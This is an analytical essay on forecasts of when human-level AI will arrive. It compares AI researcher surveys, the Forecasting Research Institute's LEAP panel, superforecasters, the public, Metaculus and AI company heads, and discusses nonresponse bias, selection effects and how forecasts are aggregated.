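| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
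| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(He gets 2110 for full automation where the paper has 2116.)

His median year is 26 years later than the famous one, almost entirely because he pooled the questions. When he kept them separate, his methods gave nearly the same median years as the original methods. Taking the median instead of the mean changes the ends of the distribution, and it helps move the 80% date for full automation to before the twenty-ninth century.

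The pooled date of 2073 is a better summary if the two questions describe the same event, because pooling then corrects for differences in wording and stops readers from picking the date they prefer. If respondents pictured a different event when they read "occupation", 2073 isn't a forecast for either event. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Giving both original dates requires fewer assumptions.

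He is much surer that summaries should show how far researchers disagree. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near zero and near certainty, and few researchers hold a view close to the average. The survey's narrow confidence band shows only how precisely the organizers know that average. In a large sample, it would stay narrow even if half the field strongly disagreed with the other half.

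### Who is missing

Because 85% of the people invited to the survey did not respond, those who did could easily have been the most excited or the most worried about AI. The organizers tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and by paying $50 for a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes. In an earlier test on a small group, the payment substantially raised the response rate.

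For the version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Sandkühler and colleagues also checked who had answered, using public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. These differences affect the HLMI date only if the missing people hold different views about it, and most of the traits had no significant association with the forecasts.

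Region was an exception, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else and were only 84% as likely as average to respond. A fully representative sample would therefore have been more bullish, as Grace points out, but only by less than a year. This group made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and, given its response rate, would have made up about 46% of a representative sample. Multiplying that seven-point difference by the 11-year gap gives a shift of about 0.8 years.

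Few people seem to have quit the 2023 survey because of its questions. About 15% of those who opened it answered nothing, but 95% of those who began answering finished. Why others never opened it is less clear. In 2024 the organizers let people who declined give a reason, and of the 12 who did, two objected to what such research might lead to. Grace shows that people who had hardly thought about advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction as the whole sample, so worried researchers are unlikely to account for that result. She doesn't report the same test for the HLMI date.

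All these checks compare people on the invitation list, so they can't reveal a bias in the list itself. The 2024 list was probably biased. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that staff of the frontier AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the list is drawn from. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that expert surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

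If frontier staff have shorter timelines than other researchers, 2042 is too late as an estimate for the whole profession. A rough calculation puts a limit on the error. If frontier staff should make up a tenth of the sample but are missing from it, and all of them are certain that HLMI will exist by 2042, adding them would raise the combined probability of HLMI by 2042 from 50% to 55%. On a curve about as steep as the 2023 one, the median year would then move three to five years earlier. This shift is about as large as the one between the last two rounds, and far smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations.

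### Changed minds or changed samples

Each round surveys a new set of authors, so a change in the median year could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. The surest way to tell would be to ask the same people the same questions again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but they reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts points out in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Any difference between their results and those of 2016 could therefore come from the wording.

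The forecast dates moved most between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which came before and after ChatGPT's launch, and indirect evidence suggests that researchers changed their minds. The 2023 round invited authors from four more venues, but respondents who had published at the original two gave, as a group, an HLMI date within about three months of the others'. Younger researchers replacing older ones wouldn't explain the shift either, since time in the field had no significant effect on the forecasts. The shift is also too large to be sampling luck. Among respondents who supplied dates, the average date for a 50% chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, moved about 12 years earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 17 years.

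The five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 is less certain. The response rate fell by a third, the organizers removed nearly a quarter of the replies, and more of the most bullish employers may have dropped out of the venues. Losing those employers would have made the sample more bearish, so the real shift in opinion could be larger than five years.

The December 2024 answers are also two years old, and researchers' views may have moved again. In October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. AGI here meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well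 as a well-trained person. This is a much easier milestone than HLMI because the system doesn't have to be cheaper than a person or do physical work. Because the milestones differ and the Cybernews sample is tiny, the two surveys can't show how far opinion has moved. But a forecaster who says today that HLMI will arrive in 2038 is bullish compared with researchers in December 2024, and may be close to the middle of the field now.

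## Comparing researchers, superforecasters and the general public on the same questions

Researchers' forecasts can differ from another group's because the questions were worded differently or asked at different times, and two surveys of researchers can differ for the same reasons. To measure the difference between the groups themselves, a study has to ask all of them the same questions within the same few weeks.

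Results also depend on which people are sampled. Karger and colleagues collected answers for their study of AI's economic effects between October 2025 and February 2026, and the median economist gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 10% chance. A different panel of economists answered the same question in February and early March 2026, and their median was 20%. For "slow" progress, the two medians were 40% and 25%. Both gaps are wider than the gap between any two groups within either survey. In the first survey, superforecasters and economists both had a median of 10% for rapid progress, but comparing those superforecasters with the second survey's economists would suggest that economists thought it twice as likely.

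The second panel of economists was part of LEAP, the repeated survey that FRI runs. LEAP avoids most of these problems because its experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions in the same weeks.

### How FRI built the panel

FRI started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years. About once a month it sends out a "wave" of five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the first three waves.

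FRI looked for experts whom a government might consult, so its panel differs from the published authors in the AI Impacts surveys. Only 76 of the 339 panelists are computer scientists. Another 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. FRI found the computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and the industry staff through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded companies. Twelve panelists had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

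Of the about 4,000 candidates on FRI's final list, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Invitees could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. Compared with the experts on FRI's original list, those who took part were more likely to have ties to effective altruism (28% versus 14%), a movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and less likely to work for leading AI labs (8% versus 18%). Both differences might affect their forecasts.

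FRI corrected for this with "raking", a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives each person's answer a weight, then adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the weighted sample roughly matches the target on all of them. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the sample and staff of leading labs 16%. FRI also gave the four professions equal weight. In each wave, the typical group forecast hardly moved, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations.

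The superforecasters were easier to recruit, since 60 of the 67 FRI invited took part. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest had excelled on a public forecasting website. FRI did not weight their answers.

For the public sample, FRI invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in its earlier research through an online survey platform. It favored people who had stuck with demanding projects lasting several weeks. Few Republicans over 50 and few people without education beyond high school joined at first, so FRI recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party.

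Weighting can't make this sample typical in every way. Someone who has spent weeks making forecasts for a research institute is probably more used to thinking about probabilities than most people. If that experience brings people closer to the experts' views, LEAP understates the gap between experts and the public.

The median superforecaster also spent more time on each survey (90 minutes) than the median expert (44 minutes) or member of the public (29 minutes). Pay ranged from $8 per survey for the public to about $167 for experts, and FRI added prizes for accuracy to encourage people to report what they really believed.

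### What the groups predicted in 2025

The first three waves included 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, use or impact. Many covered several years, and some also required low, middle and high estimates, so together they produced 68 forecasts. FRI tested each forecast for a statistically significant difference between groups. It published the results as percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

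| Compared with experts | Expected less progress | No significant difference | Expected more progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 48 (71%) | 6 (9%) | 14 (21%) |
| Superforecasters | 18 (26%) | 47 (69%) | 3 (4%) |

The public was therefore more bearish than experts on most forecasts, while superforecasters usually gave answers similar to the experts'. But the table exaggerates how much closer superforecasters were to experts than the public was, because a test on 60 people misses differences that a test on 1,400 people detects. On one forecast about drugs, a slight difference between experts and the public was statistically significant, but a larger difference between experts and superforecasters was not.

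Cliff's delta gives a fairer comparison because its expected size doesn't depend on how many people answered. For experts and the public, it is the share of all possible expert-public pairs in which the expert predicts more progress, minus the share in which the member of the public does. Across these forecasts, it was 16 percentage points between experts and the public and 9.8 between experts and superforecasters. If ties are rare, the expert predicts more progress in about 58% of pairs with a member of the public and 55% of pairs with a superforecaster, both closer to 50% than the table suggests.

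The 68 forecasts also aren't independent, because a forecaster's opinion about a topic affects their answers for every year and every estimate. Superforecasters expected more progress than experts on three forecasts, all from one question about drugs discovered by AI. A third of the forecasts on which they expected less progress came from a question about driverless cars.

The order of the groups changed from question to question. The table below gives the median answers to the questions about cars and drugs, and to one question from the fourth wave. FRI ran that wave in November and December 2025 and reported it in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

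| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

Each group is the most bullish on one of these questions. Driverless cars made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in late 2024, so all three groups' forecasts imply enormous growth, but the superforecasters were more cautious than even the public. For the tiny companies, one group's median is a year earlier than the experts' and the other's is a year later. All three groups gave a 5% chance that three such companies would exist by the end of 2027.

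For 2027, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of these sales, while the median member of the public expected 2.5%. For 2040, the experts' figure was higher, at 25% against 15%. Experts may have given the lower figure for 2027 because they knew more about how long a drug takes to reach the market. Several pointed out that approval often takes over ten years, which limits sales in 2027 however good the technology is, but matters much less by 2040.

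Carelessness does not seem to have pushed the public's answers consistently in either direction, so it probably does not explain their lower forecasts. FRI had accuracy scores for 832 members of the public from 24 earlier questions, on subjects such as the weather and share prices, and compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half. The two groups gave statistically similar answers on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

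The four kinds of expert did not differ systematically either. FRI compared each of the six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is weak evidence for the popular idea that economists are skeptics and industry staff are enthusiasts. The study could have missed moderate differences, because each profession had only about 70 to 120 people. But nothing suggests that the computer scientists were as bearish as the public, so the gap between experts and the public probably holds for AI researchers too.

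FRI also contrasted its experts with the heads of AI companies. The median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, whereas Elon Musk had agreed with a post claiming that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The company heads are evidently more bullish, but nobody can measure the gap because they never answered LEAP's questions. Only 20 of the panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show reliably whether staff share their employers' public timelines.

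### The mistake in the question about rapid progress

On the broadest question in the first wave, the public seemed more bullish than the experts. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it could outperform any human software engineer and condense years of research into days or weeks. In the first release of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability, and the public gave it 26%.

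These figures were not probabilities of rapid progress, because panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Two people with very different expectations could give almost the same answer, as these imaginary panelists do:

| | Panelist A | Panelist B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 20% | 5% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 80% |
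| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 10% | 20% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 24% | 23% |

Panelist A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Panelist B does, but they give similar answers because B expects many colleagues to call progress rapid even when it isn't.

The best answer also depended on the scoring rule. FRI penalized the square of each error, so Panelist A's best answer was the expected share, 24%. If A had simply given the most likely share, the answer would have been 10%, because A thinks progress probably won't be rapid. Few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a survey, and the scenario descriptions ran to several pages. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question, so we can't infer what every answer meant from the wording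 alone.

After critics pointed out the problem, FRI revised the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI asked about the panel because reasonable people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so FRI can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. The critics agreed that a question that can be scored is useful, but thought FRI should also have asked people directly for their own probabilities.

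A second complaint was that even the "slow" scenario described a good deal of progress, which left no option for someone who expected AI to stall. FRI replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower. Other panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that people disagreed about the present as well as the future.

The mistake barely affects the overall comparison between experts and the public. Without this question, the public expected less progress than experts on 48 of 67 forecasts (72%). But excluding it removes what looked like the clearest evidence that the public was bullish.

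The public may be no more bearish than experts about a sudden leap in AI, even though it expects less progress on most specific measures. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 18.1%, and economists gave it 14.0%. In LEAP's February 2026 wave, the median was 20% for both the public and the experts as a whole.

### Superforecasters overtake experts on some questions

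In the fourth wave, experts and superforecasters still mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, experts still tended to expect more. For example, the median expert predicted that the world's largest data centers would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, compared with 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. But in early 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat their own score on ForecastBench two years sooner than experts did.

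It was different again in the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AGI arrives, if it does before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

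The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so the three-year gap isn't explained by different views about whether it will arrive at all. The gap is also small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since the median expert's dates for a 25% and a 75% chance were 26 years apart. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was almost the same as the other two groups', but it expected AI to master eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did. It seems to have expected progress to slow down more after 2026 than they did.

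Superforecasters could have overtaken experts because they changed their minds or because FRI asked about different things. To measure changes of mind, FRI repeated a first-wave question about how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, level 8 of the century and level 9 of the millennium. FRI compared the average levels among people who had answered both times.

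| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between them. The superforecasters' most common top choice was a technology of the decade in the first wave and a technology of the century by spring. The public barely moved, so the gap between it and the experts widened. The same people answered the same question about nine months apart, so new panelists can't account for the changes.

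Superforecasters became more impressed by AI, but in spring 2026 they still rated its importance slightly lower than the experts did. In February they had also given the rapid scenario a lower probability, with a median of 15% against the experts' 20%. They were more bullish than the experts on questions about AGI and about AI's measured performance at software and forecasting. Many of the questions on which they were more bearish in 2025 were about how far AI would spread through the economy, including driverless cars and electricity use. The reversal therefore probably reflects the different subjects of the questions as well as changes of opinion. The importance question was the first that FRI had repeated, so the spring wave can't show how the same people's AGI dates had changed.

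### How much of the disagreement lies between groups

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the importance question twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. Most of these changes cancel out in the group average, so a small change in the average can hide large individual changes.

The same happens with disagreement at a single point in time. To measure it, FRI asked people for a range as well as a central forecast, and fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. Mixing all these distributions together gives a pooled distribution, which shows everything that the panel as a whole thinks might happen. Its variance, a measure of how spread out it is, has two parts:

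Total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's mean forecasts

The total variance in a group's forecasts combines uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them. Suppose one person expects driverless cars to make 10% of trips, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 10. Their variances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is 100. The total is 162.5, of which 38% is uncertainty within the two people and 62% is disagreement between them.

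In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other contribute almost equally to the variation in forecasts across all the questions that allowed this calculation, but the balance varies with how far ahead they forecast. When experts predicted how many working hours generative AI would assist, their own uncertainty made up 65% of the variation for 2025 but 53% for 2030, as the share due to disagreement grew.

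For the public, individual uncertainty made up only 37% of the total, compared with 49% for experts. A lower share could mean that people's opinions vary more or that they give narrower ranges. On driverless cars, the narrower ranges were responsible. Members of the public disagreed with one another somewhat less than experts did. The middle half of their central forecasts ran from 5% to 29% of trips, compared with 10% to 40% for experts. But they were much surer of their own answers, typically giving a range of 5% to 20%, compared with 8% to 35% for experts.

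FRI's figures for driverless cars allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation lies between the three groups, which FRI did not calculate itself. As before, disagreement between people divides into differences between group averages and differences between people in the same group. The estimate gives the groups equal weight, uses their medians as averages and infers each group's spread from the middle half of its answers.

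| Source of variation in forecasts for driverless cars, 2030 | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty | 47% |
| Differences between people in the same group | 50% |
| Differences between the groups | 3% |

The exact shares depend on these simplifications, especially because the answers are skewed toward high values. But the groups' share would have to be several times larger to come close to either of the others. The question on driverless cars had one of the larger gaps between experts and superforecasters, so the groups' share is probably even smaller on most other questions.

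Groups can differ little even when individuals differ widely, because every group contains nearly the whole range of opinion. A quarter of the experts expected driverless cars to make at most 10% of trips, below the public's median of 12%. A quarter of the public expected at least 29%, well above the experts' median of 20%. Whether someone is an expert is therefore a poor guide to whether they are bullish about driverless cars.

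The gap between groups can still matter to someone who relies on a group's median, because a median mostly cancels out individual differences but not a difference shared across the whole group. A city planning for driverless taxis would prepare for them to carry 20% of trips if it followed the experts and 8% if it followed the superforecasters.

The study by Karger and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a separately recruited sample of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, superforecasters 45.0% and the public 40.8%. Within each of these groups, the middle half of the answers spanned at least 35 percentage points. Every group's median forecast for annual US economic growth in the late 2020s was between 2.4% and 2.5%.

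The study also found that the balance between uncertainty and disagreement depends heavily on the question. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variation in the economists' and AI professionals' forecasts of economic growth in the late 2020s, but only 48% for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050. These experts had similar views about near-term growth but disagreed much more about labor force participation in 2050.

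When Karger and colleagues asked people to assume rapid AI progress, the median economist expected annual economic growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI industry or policy professional expected 5.3%. The gap was similar in the February 2026 wave of LEAP, with medians of 4.0% for economists, 5.5% for computer scientists and 6.0% for AI industry and policy staff. So although the professions agreed in LEAP's first three waves, they differ on how much economic growth very capable AI would bring.

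## Testing whether a gap between groups comes from who joins them

A group's forecast can be early just because the people who join already expected AI to arrive early. Because of this selection effect, a difference between two groups' medians doesn't show whether one group knows something the other doesn't, even when both answered the same question in the same week.

Suppose five people in 2026 give 2030, 2040, 2055, 2080 and 2120 as their median years for human-level AI. The median for all five is 2055. If only those who expect human-level AI within 30 years think the field is worth a career, the first three enter it, and their median is 2040. The field then looks 15 years more bullish than the population it came from, though nobody has learned anything that changed their forecast. Comparing the three who entered with the two who stayed out gives a larger gap of 60 years, because the outsiders'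 median is 2100.

The same survey result could come from what people learn after entering the field. If all five had started at 2055, and the three who entered had then seen evidence that moved them to 2040, the field's median would also be 2040. Outsiders should follow the field's median if evidence produced it, but correct for bias if it came from who joined.

Selection can happen again when people decide whether to publish their forecasts. If only the one of the three who expects AI by 2030 publishes a forecast, anyone who collects public predictions will miss the other two.

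### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected several decades of predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people who made them into four groups. In the predictions made since 2000, people working on AGI, then a small specialty within AI, were far more bullish than other AI researchers.

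| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Each person's year is roughly the first in which their statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The years for the most bullish members of the two research groups differed by about five years, but those for the most bearish differed by at least sixty.

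In its essay on selection bias, AI Impacts argued that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and optimists about AGI are more likely to choose that specialty. This predicts the order in the table, at least for the researchers and "others". AI Impacts thought selection was likely to explain at most the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and the rest of the field. It attributed most of the bias to the AGI researchers' forecasts, because losing a few optimists barely changes the median of a much larger group. But it said it could not rule out expertise as an explanation.

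Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered several explanations for these researchers' early forecasts. Their work might have shown them something others had not yet seen, or they might have been overconfident about their own projects, as people usually are. She examined whether the spread of dates could distinguish between the explanations. Overconfidence might shorten everyone's timeline by the same fraction, selection of people who already expected AI soon would leave mostly the early part of the wider field's range, and expertise might produce a narrower range. All three seemed to fit the data roughly.

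The data also had two problems. A colleague had sorted the people quickly and probably already knew some of their dates, and the predictions were spread over at least 12 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) avoided both problems by asking four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is an easier standard to meet than the AI Impacts definition. People at an AGI conference gave a median of 2040 and the field's 100 most-cited authors gave 2050, a gap of 10 years compared with 18 in the earlier data.

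The groups also replied at different rates, from 65% of the AGI group to 29% of the most-cited authors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that AGI researchers were predisposed to early dates and describes them as the keenest to take part. Some were probably keen because they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted the conference. Participants in an earlier conference that Müller had organized also replied at a high rate (49%), but many of them were critical of large claims about AI, and their median date was 2048. The AGI group gave 72 of the 170 responses, enough to bring the combined median down to 2040, although the medians of the other three groups were all 2048 or later.

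Events since then have made the AGI researchers' dates look better than their colleagues'. By December 2024, AI researchers in general expected HLMI by 2042, under a stricter definition. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, 2033 will have been an excellent forecast. The knowledge explanation predicts that forecasts will converge like this as information spreads from the people who had it first. But a group selected for optimism would look equally good if progress turned out to be fast.

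The groups' views on how HLMI would be achieved are a better test than their dates. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, while none of the most-cited authors did. Brain emulation has contributed little to the progress that has since shortened timelines, which came from neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose those three, and people's choice of approach had no relevant correlation with their dates. The AGI researchers may therefore have been right about how fast AI would progress without foreseeing what would drive it, which fits optimism somewhat better than inside knowledge.

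### AI Digest's respondents and AI researchers

AI Digest's survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, so it overlapped with AI Impacts' December survey of researchers. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and Epoch AI reports that 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers' date was 2042, 12 years later than the AI Digest median.

The two groups came to their surveys in very different ways. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they recruited through their own networks, AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Dean and Lifland worked at the AI Futures Project, which is known for short timelines. Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, all well-known writers on AI's future, shared their own forecasts, and some of their followers may have taken the survey. An open survey has no list of invitees, so nobody can calculate a response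 rate or find out how the people who ignored it differ from those who took it.

We can't attribute all 12 years of the gap to recruitment, because the milestones differed. AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, whereas AI Impacts' definition also includes physical tasks, which require very capable robots.

The organizers also collected and combined the answers differently. AI Digest asked for the year with a 50% probability, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median answer. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, the median answer to that kind of question was 2043, four years earlier than the published 2047. If the difference was the same in 2024, AI Digest's method would have moved the researchers' date from 2042 to about 2038, leaving a gap of eight years.

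News may explain some of the remaining gap. In late December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The previous best was 2%, and the median prediction of earlier respondents for the end of 2025 was below 24%. Of the 413 people on AI Digest's leaderboard, 275 forecast after the announcement, while at least some of AI Impacts' researchers probably answered before it.

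Only about 15% of AI Digest's respondents had worked or studied in AI for more than five years, whereas the median among the researchers was five years. If the respondents knew more, it was not because of long experience. They may have followed the newest models more closely than a specialist has time to. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores no better than those who expected it later. This suggests that the remaining gap comes more from a difference in outlook, which recruitment would select for, than from a difference in knowledge. Nobody gave both definitions to the same people, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from leaving out physical work.

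### The Metaculus crowd

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its scoring system encourages members to update their forecasts by rewarding accuracy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* explains. Sarma and colleagues suspect that users of such platforms tend to be particular kinds of technologist. In 2020, however, Metaculus's median date for AGI was about 2070.

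Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has drawn about 1,900 forecasters. Undated copies of the question can be ordered by their number of forecasters. The median was April 2030 with 1,499 forecasters and later July 2032 with 1,741. The October 2025 date appeared beside a related question by Metaculus member Anthony (2020), and the latest comes from Metaculus' list of AGI questions.

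| When | Forecasters | Median for AGI | 25% to 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not reported | about 2070 | not reported |
| Before October 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Before October 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| Late October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| After mid-May 2026 | about 1,900 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

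The Metaculus crowd was once more bearish than AI researchers but is now more bullish. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, Metaculus was about ten years more bearish, and now it is about twelve years more bullish than researchers were in December 2024. A constant surplus of enthusiasts can't explain that reversal. Either more bullish people joined or members changed their minds faster than researchers did. A steady arrival of enthusiasts would only have moved the median date earlier, but it moved more than three years later before it came back. Faster updating therefore probably explains much of the change. Metaculus lets people revise a forecast on any day, while AI Impacts has surveyed researchers only four times.

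The milestone may also make the crowd look more bullish than it is. Manifold's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria from Metaculus. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges converse with it through text, images and audio files and try to tell it from a person. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic abilities and high scores on two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). The system doesn't have to do every job or cost less than a worker. Sarma and colleagues think that narrow criteria like these make platforms' dates earlier. The robotics requirement makes them later, since an AI that could do all office work might still fail it.

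Metaculus also has a question about when a "weakly general" AI will arrive, which is an easier milestone. The median forecast was January 2026 when The Decoder wrote about it. That month passed without such an AI, and the median is now September 2027.

### Heads of AI companies

Company heads have inside information and a commercial interest in predicting that AGI will come early. Selection probably plays a part too, because someone who expects AGI in a century is unlikely to found a company to build it. All three would make their forecasts earlier, so the dates alone don't show which matters most.

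Sarma and colleagues report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave about a 50% chance by 2030. All three would gain from public excitement, but their dates differ, so a commercial motive alone can't explain the dates. Hassabis, the most cautious of the three, can rely on Google's money. This is consistent with the need to raise funds leading to earlier forecasts, but three people are far too few to show it.

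Large technology companies spend over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues argue that this spending isn't independent support for early dates, because the biggest investors are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. A company might also invest without expecting AGI soon, because it would lose so much if a competitor got there first.

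Some recent statements are harder to explain as salesmanship. In September 2026, a Bloomberg article carried in Greek by Insider.gr reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and that Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown. Slowing down would cost both companies money, so these statements are some evidence that the two men believe their own timelines. According to the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's new Astra model might begin the AGI era. He may believe this too, but he said it while OpenAI was launching a product.

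Inside information should help most with forecasts for the next few months, because today's unreleased models will be public by then, and much less with forecasts for 2035. If company heads were more accurate than outsiders on short-term forecasts but not long-term ones, their advantage would come from inside information. Anonymous surveys of the companies' engineers would also help, though many engineers own shares in their company.

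### Tests that separate selection from knowledge

When organizers invite a random sample from a defined population, people can't volunteer, although they can still decline. The sample also gives organizers something to compare with a self-selected group, so they can check for selection bias instead of assuming it. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* about when computers will have subjective experience. They recruited the experts largely through research groups and professional contacts, and warned that the sample probably contained too many people who found the idea plausible. The experts' median probability reached 50% in 2050. A larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola and Saad cite, had also produced a median of 2050, as had a survey of the American public. The expected bias didn't show up in the date, although Caviola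 and Saad's milestone was somewhat harder because it required a capacity for welfare roughly as great as a human's.

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers contains only people who chose to work on AI. To test whether that choice explains a gap between groups, someone would have to collect students' forecasts before they pick a specialty and again several years later. In the five-person example, the first round would show that the three future researchers already had the earliest dates. If they learned something from working in the field, their dates would change after they entered it.

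*Forecasting AI Progress* was the first study of AI timelines to recontact earlier respondents, but it reworded its questions, which makes the earlier and later answers harder to compare. LEAP avoids this problem by repeating the same question about AI's importance. The superforecasters' answers moved closer to the experts', as expected if the experts had noticed something first. But the experts' answers rose too, so both groups were also reacting to new events.

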